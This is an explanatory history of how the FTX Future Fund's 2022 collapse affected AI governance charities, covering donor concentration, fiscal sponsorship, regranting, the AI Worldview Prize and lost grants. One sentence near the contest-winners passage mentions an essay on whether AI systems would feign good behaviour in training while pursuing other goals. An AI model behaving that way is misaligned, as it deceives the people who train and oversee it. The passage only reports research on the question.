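# The Collapse of the FTX Future Fund and AI Governance Organizations, 2022–2023

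## AI governance organizations and their funders at the start of 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that paid for work on artificial intelligence, pandemics and other issues affecting humanity's long-term future. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November with the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of the fund's money. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. Governments soon wanted advice on AI, and those who had prepared to give it included researchers at small charities. Some of these charities had taken Future Fund money or operated under the same legal entity as groups that had. How badly the collapse could hurt them depended a good deal on their funding before the fund existed, which came from a handful of donors.

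### The organizations and their work

AI governance is research and advice on the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. The boundaries are loose. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, counted norms and politics as well as laws, and companies as well as governments. Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna back with their fortune. (It has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

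Some AI governance researchers tried to forecast how capable AI would become and how soon, because the answer affects which policies are worth having. Others designed policy tools or turned them into recommendations that officials could act on. Organizations also put a fair amount of effort into fellowships and courses to bring more people into the field.

The field was small. Around 2021, perhaps 60 people worldwide worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. A broader count of all non-technical work on the risks of advanced AI comes to about 100 full-time jobs in 2022.

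The best-known group was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Its researchers published a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in 2021, along with a review of the US government's existing legal powers over AI. They also produced a history of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. In the discussion under GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a staff member described most of the work so far as fairly foundational, with more concrete advice to policymakers appearing only in the previous year or two.

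Other groups were smaller or worked mainly on other subjects. The Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats, had 3.6 full-time-equivalent researchers in 2022. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was a young think tank in Geneva that worked with the United Nations system. Rethink Priorities had 28 staff at the end of 2021, but it was a general research group with a large animal welfare programme, and AI governance was a new and minor part of its work.

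AI governance is easily confused with two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, and in 2022 the term mostly meant technical research on catastrophic risk. The governance groups above shared that worry about catastrophe and drew on many of the same donors. AI ethics groups instead worked on harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems in policing or welfare, and they had other funders. In *Annual report 2022*, Catherine Miller, director of the European AI Fund, counted 13 foundations behind the fund. It supported 16 organizations and added 14 more that year, with specialties ranging from algorithmic auditing to strategic litigation, and its grantees were lobbying hard over the European Union's AI Act. Miller still called the sector "small and emergent", but the fund could lose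 one of its 13 foundations and carry on, whereas GovAI could not have counted on surviving the loss of its largest donor.

### Why effective altruists paid for it

Most of the money for the groups focused on catastrophic risks came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Its early followers gave largely to charities that fight malaria and extreme poverty. Some took up "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job, often in finance, and donating a large part of the salary. They reasoned that a trader might do more good by paying for several charity workers than by becoming one.

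Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, led donors from causes such as malaria nets to AI. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If their lives count as much as present ones, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, could outweigh a large benefit to people today. Many longtermists thought advanced AI was among the most likely causes of such a disaster. They also saw that hardly anyone was paying for work to prevent it, so they expected an extra dollar to do more good there than in a better-funded field.

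An obvious weakness of this argument is its assumption that donors can tell which work lowers the risk. Muehlhauser openly acknowledged that this assumption was shaky. He was concerned with what he called transformative AI, software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and he found it hard to name intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or might raise it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because the donor does not know whether the effect is positive or negative.

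Such doubt can greatly weaken the case for a grant. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of that 40 percent is really a chance of doing equal harm, the expected value falls to 0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, and the grant is no longer worth making at any price.

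Open Philanthropy therefore leaned towards funding training and research that might settle such questions, and supported advocacy only for the few goals its staff had come to trust. It also struggled for years to find governance grants that met its standard, partly because few people had both the skills and the interest. This matters for judging the effects of the Future Fund's later disappearance, because although small groups were short of money in 2021, the field's main donor would have gladly spent more on governance if it had found more people and projects to back.

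### How few donors there were

GovAI's finances show the donor structure most clearly. According to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main online forum, Open Philanthropy had given the group almost $3 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and EA Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy's share, about four fifths of the listed total, came in two grants. The first, in May 2020, was $450,000 towards visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, and the second was $2,537,600 over two years.

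The funders relied heavily on a few donors. Open Philanthropy spent mainly the money of Moskovitz and Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed mainly that of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. EA Funds collected from many smaller donors, but its Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI work, got about 40 percent of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. A group with grants from all three could therefore have depended on Open Philanthropy both directly and through the Long-Term Future Fund.

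The wiki's list is incomplete. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's acting director, reported raising $3.8 million in 2021 and thanked two funders not on the list, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and a donor who gave through an organization called Effective Giving. A comment posted under the report on GovAI's behalf said this donor was a non-profit that was funded from outside the AI industry and wished to stay anonymous. Effective Ventures' audited *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2022 put GovAI's income at £5.6 million, roughly $7.5 million at that year's exchange rates and about twice the wiki's total. The unlisted donors probably account for much of the difference. GovAI therefore had more support than the public grant lists suggest, but still from only a few donors.

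By June 2022, GovAI had spent only £0.7 million in its first months outside Oxford and held £4.9 million in reserve, so it was in no danger of missing payroll.

The narrow funding base was partly deliberate. GovAI said on its website at the time that it did not accept money from private companies. This was sensible for a group that might have to recommend regulating those companies, but it ruled out the richest potential donors in the field. Readers of the 2021 announcement questioned GovAI's independence from companies because Dafoe was about to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while remaining a co-leader of GovAI. Staff replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decision.

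Total philanthropic spending on AI governance around 2021 is hard to estimate. Muehlhauser published a list of Open Philanthropy's relevant grants, but warned that many of them also paid for other work, so their sum would be too high. Large grants that cover several years also make any single year's total misleading. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants across all its causes in 2021, much of it to charities working on global health. The larger GovAI grant, which was meant to last two years, equals well under 1 percent of that. A funding decision that barely affected Open Philanthropy's budget could therefore have doubled GovAI or closed it.

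### Fiscal sponsorship

GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on Dafoe's appointment at Oxford, and when he moved to DeepMind, Oxford would not let him hold both posts. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit, which its leaders had already considered because they expected far less administration outside the university. It left Oxford in November 2021.

GovAI's independence was qualified, because it operated through a fiscal sponsor instead of setting up its own charity at that point. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that legally houses another project and holds its money. The sponsor receives the grants, signs the contracts and handles the payroll, while the project's leaders decide what research to do. This arrangement suits a group of a dozen people because they can hire within weeks, and donors can give to a charity whose status is already settled.

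GovAI's sponsor was Effective Ventures, a pair of affiliated charities in Britain and the United States. Until August 2022 the British charity was called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name it shared with one of its own projects, which still uses it. Open Philanthropy therefore described its $2.5 million grant as going to GovAI "via the Centre for Effective Altruism", meaning the charity, which was the legal recipient.

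Effective Ventures, which hosted GovAI, recorded GovAI's money as a restricted fund, so the trustees could spend it only on GovAI. This restriction did not make GovAI a separate legal entity. A claimant would sue Effective Ventures, and a regulator would investigate the whole charity, whichever project had caused the trouble. GovAI could therefore be exposed through a donor to another of the charity's projects, however careful it was about its own donors.

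The two Effective Ventures charities housed 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can, which signs people up to donate part of their income; EA Funds; and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Grantmakers and the groups they might fund therefore sat within one legal structure. Effective Ventures took in about £112 million in donations and grants in the year to June 2022, compared with roughly £40 million for the two charities the year before. The FTX Foundation was among its larger funders, and after FTX's bankruptcy the trustees acknowledged that both charities might face claims for the return of that money.

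The organizations and their funders also shared people. Tasha McCauley and the philosopher Toby Ord were trustees of the British charity and members of GovAI's advisory board, which also included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who became a trustee in July 2021, later ran the Future Fund. This overlap, unsurprising in such a small field, let money move quickly between people who knew and trusted each other's work. It also meant that a scandal around one donor would affect others in the field.

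### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was the most successful example of earning to give that the movement had produced. He took up the idea as a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went to work for the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies on its own account, and in 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange that held customers' money and digital coins and let them trade with one another. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. The two companies were supposed to be separate, but Alameda was secretly drawing on FTX customers' deposits. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

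At the start of 2022 almost nobody outside the companies knew this. The field depended on two or three fortunes, and Sam Bankman-Fried's looked like another, possibly the largest, although most of it consisted of stakes in his own businesses and coins they had issued. He gave through the FTX Foundation, which was started in February 2021, according to the EA Forum. The foundation began with a program to offset the exchange's carbon emissions and a fellowship that brought effective altruists to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. It launched the Future Fund in late February 2022.

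## What the Future Fund paid for, February to September 2022

The Future Fund opened for applications on 28 February 2022. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. That range ran from about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's total for 2021 to well over twice that total. FTX had no record of giving on this scale. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the exchange had by then set aside just over $18 million for charity, including $8.7 million contributed by its users.

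Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had made grants at Open Philanthropy. He ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined them by June. Besides Bankman-Fried, the major contributors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three were senior figures in his companies, so if the companies failed, none of the four donors would be able to keep funding grants.

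AI was one of the fund's areas of interest, alongside biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. The staff published a list of 38 projects they wanted someone to start, and hoped above all for ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They treated 2022 as a test of ways for a very small team to give away large sums quickly.

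### Regranting, the open call and staff-led grants

Regranting means giving outside individuals their own budgets to recommend grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* explains the idea that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities, but people working in a field might. The program began in late February with about 20 regrantors and grew to more than 100 in early April. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial and gave each regrantor between $100,000 and a few million dollars to allocate. At least 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budgets.

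A regrantor who found a promising person or project sent a recommendation to the fund. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. Unless they found a problem, they approved it, usually within 72 hours. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this speed mattered. A regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student whose offer from a law firm would soon expire. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity policy instead.

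The fund paid regrantors for both the volume and the quality of their grants, and paid them more if it later backed a project they had started. More than half had made no grants by mid-June, even though paying for volume gave them a reason to recommend too many. Their names were secret. In the comments under the June update, several readers defended the secrecy because applicants would pester or flatter anyone on a public list. One of them conceded that it also made nepotism easier and accountability weaker. Once the open call had closed, it also left policy researchers without the right contacts no obvious way to ask for money.

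By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Of these, 110 were under $50,000 each and came to about $2 million, while 11 awards of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the total.

The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March, and drew over 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, or 4 percent, at a cost of about $26–27 million. First reviewers scored each application out of ten, with six or better meaning that it deserved fairly close consideration. They gave 20 percent of applications such a score, and the fund accepted 18 percent of those. Applications aimed directly at the fund's priorities did much better than average.

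Some applicants had trouble determining the FTX Foundation's legal status. In comments on the launch announcement, staff at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that state law and university policy required them to confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status, but they could not. Another reader asked whether it was a private foundation, which mattered to anyone proposing governance work because American rules on paying for policy advocacy depend on the answer.

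Staff also made 25 grants and investments on their own initiative, worth about $73 million, more than half of the fund's spending to that point. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, just under $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and websites, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine.

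| Channel, to June 2022 | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI | Value of AI awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All channels | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

(The columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.)

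The two largest grants went to Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism. They came to about $29 million, or 22 percent of everything the fund had awarded by June. Both organizations, like GovAI, belonged to Effective Ventures, where Beckstead was a trustee. Kahn (2022) pointed out in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Longview's website also listed Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. GovAI does not appear on the fund's public list of grants, but a good deal of FTX money was going to the two charities that held GovAI's reserves.

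### What the fund thought had worked

The Future Fund's staff liked regranting best. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects regrantors found, and these seemed to them about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. About 80 percent of the regranted money went to things they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring much to the regrantor. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

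The open call disappointed the fund's staff. They had hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but most of the applications they found interesting came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems. Reviewing took about twice as long as planned, largely because of borderline cases, and they decided not to run another call in the following months. One reader objected that three weeks was hardly enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to work out a fundable idea. That seems right, so the call could not show much about whether such founders existed.

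Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had expected the best of their staff-led grants to get funding anyway, and that experience had been consistent with this. If they were right, the staff-led grants, which were the largest part of the fund, would have been the easiest for other donors to replace after the collapse. The regrants would have been harder to replace because no other large donor knew the recipients. But this assumes that other donors would have had money to spare, which was less plausible in December 2022 than in June.

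These were also the fund's opinions of its own work after four months, when hardly any grantees had results to show. The staff acknowledged this and marked several outcomes of regranting as too early to judge. They had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only make recommendations. One reader suggested using such randomness to measure the effect of different kinds of grantmaker, and checking a few years later how applicants just above the funding line compared with those just below it. The fund planned a more systematic review of regranting after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX filed for bankruptcy in November.

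### The share for AI and for AI governance

AI accounted for 29 percent of the fund's awards in June but only 15 percent of their value. It received $20 million, compared with $34 million for effective altruism and $30 million for work on biological and other catastrophes. The average AI award was about $260,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund.

Most of the AI money the fund disclosed went to technical research and training. The largest item was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Cornell University got $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and colleagues to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Up to $490,000 went to a summer course in machine-learning safety for as many as 100 students.

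The fund published no separate total for AI governance, but one can be estimated from its public list of grants. A narrow count includes only grants whose descriptions mention AI policy or governance work. A wide count also includes general grants to groups that did some AI governance work, and funding for a survey of AI researchers. Advocates of regulation later cited the survey's results.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Count |
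|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | A researcher and an assistant for three years, on high-skill immigration and AI policy | Narrow and wide |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research on existential risk and AI, with outreach and policy work | Narrow and wide |
| Everett Smith | $35,000 | A policy retreat on governing AI | Narrow and wide |
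| Simon Institute | $820,000 | Work with the United Nations system on existential risks | Wide |
| Legal Priorities Project | $700,000 | A year of salaries and running costs | Wide |
| Legal Priorities Project | $480,000 | Two new hires and a summer institute | Wide |
| Rethink Priorities | $700,000 | Research and projects on humanity's long-term prospects | Wide |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A repeat of a 2016 survey of AI experts | Wide |

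The narrow count is $1.415 million, about 1 percent of the $132 million, and the wide count is $4.365 million, about 3 percent. Even the narrow count is probably too high, because the Federation of American Scientists was to spend part of its grant on immigration. If half of that grant went to immigration, the total for explicit AI policy work falls to about $0.9 million. The wide count includes much work on subjects other than AI.

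The three grants in the narrow count were the fund's most clearly governance-related spending. All three came from regrantors, outsiders whom the fund had authorized to make grants at their own discretion for six months. No listed grant from the staff or the open call mentioned AI policy in its description.

The public list, however, is incomplete. In late July 2022 it had 112 entries worth about $91 million, but the fund had already reported 262 awards worth $132 million. The list omits the single staff-led AI award, worth about $5 million, and the $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reported the $6.5 million when the bankrupt company was trying to recover it. Some of the money in these two sums may be the same. As shares of the listed awards alone, the narrow and wide counts are 1.6 and 4.8 percent.

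The fund put about $20 million into its AI category, and at least $10 million of that went to listed technical research and training. Even if all the other AI grants, including those missing from the list, had paid for governance, which is very unlikely, governance would have received no more than about $10 million from this category, or 8 percent of the fund's total. This limit does not cover grants in other categories. Longview or the Centre for Effective Altruism may also have passed some of their money on to governance work, which the list would not show.

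The June update confirms the amounts for the Federation of American Scientists and AI Impacts, but the list is the only source for the other amounts. The surviving copy dates every grant 27 July 2022, which is evidently not when the fund awarded them, so it cannot show how governance spending changed over the year. The fund also edited the list. A reader of the launch announcement noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, listed on 31 August, had later disappeared.

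These sums are modest by the field's standards. The narrow count totals less than the $2.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave GovAI in one grant. For some recipients, though, the money was very large. The Legal Priorities Project, which had a handful of researchers, had two awards worth $1.18 million, so losing this one donor could seriously harm it even though the fund had spent little on governance overall.

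### Totals of $160 million and $530 million

Kahn reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. But according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), the $160 million covers only commitments by the fund's staff, and regrantors had promised another $50 million. The lower total fits the June figures well, since the fund had then awarded $132 million and expected to add about $25 million soon. The higher total is also possible, because regranting continued through the summer.

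Neither total is the amount that charities received. Some awards were investments in companies, which came to about $19 million on the July list, mostly in biotechnology. Others never went through. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but Kahn reported that the organization's trustees turned it down after due diligence. Its founder, Max Roser, said it had received none of the money.

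The New York Times reported a much larger figure after the bankruptcy. According to its article *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022), Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million to address what they saw as the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a short summary of the newspaper's findings, says they had given or promised this money to over 70 AI-related organizations. One of these, the AI company Anthropic, accounted for $500 million, or about 94 percent.

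The $500 million that Anthropic received was an investment. A group mostly from OpenAI founded the company to build powerful AI models and study how to keep them from causing harm. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, reported that Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million Series B, a round of fundraising in which investors buy shares in a young company. Unlike a grant, the investment gave FTX a stake it could sell, and the managers of the bankrupt FTX later sold that stake to help repay the company's creditors. The money cannot have come through the Future Fund, since it was more than twice the fund's highest reported total.

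Excluding Anthropic, about $30 million remains for some 70 organizations, an average of just over $400,000 each. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also gives $30 million as the amount the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, including $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a technical non-profit. An increase to that amount from $20 million in June is plausible. The $30 million figure is a far better guide than $530 million to what AI non-profits stood to lose, though only a small part of it was for governance.

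### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund's last big AI project was a contest for work that improved its assumptions about the future of AI. On 23 September 2022, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million. They thought it quite possible that their concern with AI was a mistake, that it should be even greater, or that they were funding the wrong kind of work. They expected the answers to these questions to affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

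The contest concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would. Beckstead gave his own probabilities for three propositions, meaning the odds at which he would be willing to bet either way. Anyone whose published analysis moved one of these probabilities far enough would win $500,000.

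| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | Estimate needed for a $500,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The 15 percent is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so it is higher than Beckstead's overall estimate of such a catastrophe. The announcement gave no probability for arrival by 2070, but that probability must lie between the 20 percent for 2043 and the 60 percent for 2100. These figures put the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe between 3 percent (0.15 × 0.20) and 9 percent (0.15 × 0.60). A threefold range could matter a great deal to a donor choosing between AI and pandemics. The dates also mattered to governance researchers,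 because a policy that takes 15 years to negotiate is of little use if AGI arrives in ten.

The fund offered a top prize of $1.5 million for moving either its loss-of-control estimate or its 2043 estimate below 3 percent or above 75 percent. Prizes of $200,000 would go to work that became the standard reference on one of the questions or the standard critique of the fund's position. If nobody won any of these, the fund still promised at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, or $195,000 in total.

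The fund would judge the entries itself, but its staff recognized that entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit this had been a mistake. They arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to review some entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes but the fund had not awarded it, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The panel was a real check on the fund, though the fund noted that superforecasters had proved themselves only on much shorter-term questions.

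Entries were due by 23 December. After the bankruptcy in November, Beckstead, who had already resigned, wrote in a note added to the announcement that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. Two days after the filing, Arel (2022) asked on the EA Forum, in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, whether another donor would step in. Arel had done about two weeks of research for the contest and planned five more. On 21 November Open Philanthropy (2022) said it would hold its own contest in 2023, with less prize money and different judges.

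*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered six prizes in March 2023, worth $225,000 in total, for essays on whether AGI would arrive by 2043 or on the risk of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The contest accepted anything published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund had announced its prize, so that people who had started work for the old contest could still enter. The new prize pool was less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize, but it was slightly more than the minimum the fund had promised to pay, so entrants whose essays were useful but had no realistic chance of shifting anyone's estimate by half had lost fairly little.

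Open Philanthropy's employees were the only judges, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in the comments that an outside panel would be more likely to find the truth, because effective altruists held unusual views about AI and were prone to groupthink. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which outsiders could not easily represent.

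The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft listed six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, most of whom argued against some part of the case for alarm. One of the two $50,000 prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems were less than 1 percent likely, by default, to feign good behaviour in training while pursuing other goals. Schukraft stressed that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

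## Lost grants and replacement money, November 2022 to mid-2023

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research held much of its wealth in FTT, a digital token that FTX had issued. FTX used part of its profits to buy FTT back from holders, so the token's price depended on confidence in the exchange. If that confidence fell, Alameda's assets would lose value just when it needed to sell them. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, worth over $500 million. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Alameda had been spending their deposits, and FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November, after customers had taken out about $5 billion. Binance provisionally agreed to buy FTX that day but backed out the next day after looking at FTX's books.

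The five people who ran the Future Fund resigned on Thursday 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. By then Bankman-Fried's personal wealth had fallen by nearly 94 percent, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their resignation post on the EA Forum, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the integrity of the businesses behind the fund and said they could no longer process grants. They thought there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as private individuals.

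### What the grantees lost

The collapse hurt grantees who had been promised money that the fund had not yet paid, and others who had been paid but were planning on a renewal. It also hurt much of the field, including groups that had never dealt with the fund, because they had begun to assume that money would be plentiful for years.

Unpaid grants caused clear hardship. Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. A $158,000 Future Fund grant was to cover tuition fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but Kettnaker expected it before the first end-of-term bill. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that Kettnaker did not at first connect the news about FTX with the grant. The college gave Kettnaker until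 31 January to find other funding. Kettnaker found none, asked to put the place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

How many others were in the same position is unclear. From the fund's announcements, Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of over $100,000, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. One recipient thought that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. That seems high, since regrantors had made only 110 grants of under $50,000 by June, not all of them to students, though regranting continued through the summer. None of these counts separates grants the fund had paid from grants it had only promised. The fund's own total of $160 million or more by September also counted awards rather than payments, and the people best placed to check it against bank transfers had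 resigned.

Multi-year grants were probably the most exposed, because donors often pay them in instalments. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried charity. ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022, but Fortune (2022) reported that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. The Future Fund's largest explicit AI policy grant, $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, was for three years of work. If the fund also paid this grant in instalments, most of the money never arrived.

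Lost renewals are harder to measure because nobody had promised them, but a group that pays salaries from a one-year grant needs new money when the year ends. The Legal Priorities Project's larger award, $700,000, covered one year of salaries and running costs. Even if the fund had paid all of it before November, the group would have needed a similar sum from another source in 2023.

Expected future grants were by far the largest loss on paper. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, according to its chief executive, Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. The fund had awarded only about $200 million. When it failed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future funding for such work by more than half. But people had already acted on the forecast. Open Philanthropy had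 agreed to pay for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures wanted as a conference venue, when FTX's promises made money look abundant. Berger wrote that the grant would not have met the standard that Open Philanthropy adopted after the collapse.

The collapse also affected groups that had never taken FTX money. Under the resignation post, a member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports AI safety researchers, explained why it had accepted a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. One reason was that the grant left Open Philanthropy and other donors with more to spend elsewhere. After November the effect reversed, as groups that had relied on the Future Fund turned to the donors that GovAI and others had depended on all along, and those donors had to choose among all these groups.

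### The governance groups

No governance group on the Future Fund's public list closed over the following months. The Legal Priorities Project perhaps had the most to lose. It reported raising about $1.3 million in 2022 and spending about $1.1 million. Its two Future Fund awards totaled $1.18 million, so the fund could have supplied up to nine tenths of what the group raised. At least some of the award money had probably arrived, because one award was partly for a summer institute, and the group held one in Oxford in September, after funding became available in late April.

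The group did not shrink that winter. It had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff over 2022 and 6.7 on 1 January 2023. It wanted at least $1.1 million to stay that size for another year, and hoped to add one to three people, ideally including a senior researcher in American law to work on AI. Finding such people had been its main difficulty in 2022. It advertised three permanent senior research posts and a visiting one, received 79 applications and hired one person. It had also stopped outreach after September, two months before the collapse, because it lacked staff. Major donors and close collaborators could ask for a longer version of the group's report with confidential updates, so the public figures may be incomplete.

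The Legal Priorities Project received some replacement money in June 2023. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *Legal Priorities Project — General Support* records $170,000 from Open Philanthropy, which would have covered about eight weeks of spending at $1.1 million a year. Other donors may have given more, but this grant was much smaller than either of the Future Fund's awards.

Rethink Priorities was far better protected. It expected to spend about $7.5 million in 2022, so even losing all of its $700,000 award would have left a gap of less than a tenth of a year's costs. In its review of that year, it wrote that its reserves kept it from feeling "existentially threatened", but that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait until it found new funders. The collapse came at the end of a rapid expansion. The organization had hired 32 people in 2022, and its longtermism department,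 which included the AI governance team, had grown from three people to 19, counting fellows and temporary staff. Building a permanent AI governance team remained one of the department's main aims for 2023.

The review also estimated how much more the longtermism department needed to raise, depending on how fast the organization grew. Each estimate includes enough to end the year with 18 months of reserves.

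| Growth scenario | Still to raise by the end of 2022 | Still to raise by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $0.7 million | $3.4 million |
| About 25 percent in 2023 | $1.8 million | $5.8 million |
| 125 percent over two years | $3.4 million | $8.6 million |

Rethink Priorities calculated the $0.7 million in the no-growth row from its reserve target. The figure happens to match the Future Fund's award, but it does not measure how much of the award went unpaid. The department also had staff working on subjects other than AI. The table does show that without new donors, the department could have drawn on its reserves for a good while but could not have kept growing as it had in 2022.

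Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it often relied on a few donors, and for some projects on only one. It had done about a third of its roughly 60 pieces of research that year on commission. Its main client was Open Philanthropy, which was also the donor it most needed after the Future Fund collapsed.

Much less is known about the other recipients. The Future Fund did not publish how much it had paid out of its grants to the Simon Institute and Olle Häggström. The institute could have lost anywhere from nothing to the full $820,000, while Häggström had a professorship to fall back on. AI Impacts had already carried out its survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before the collapse.

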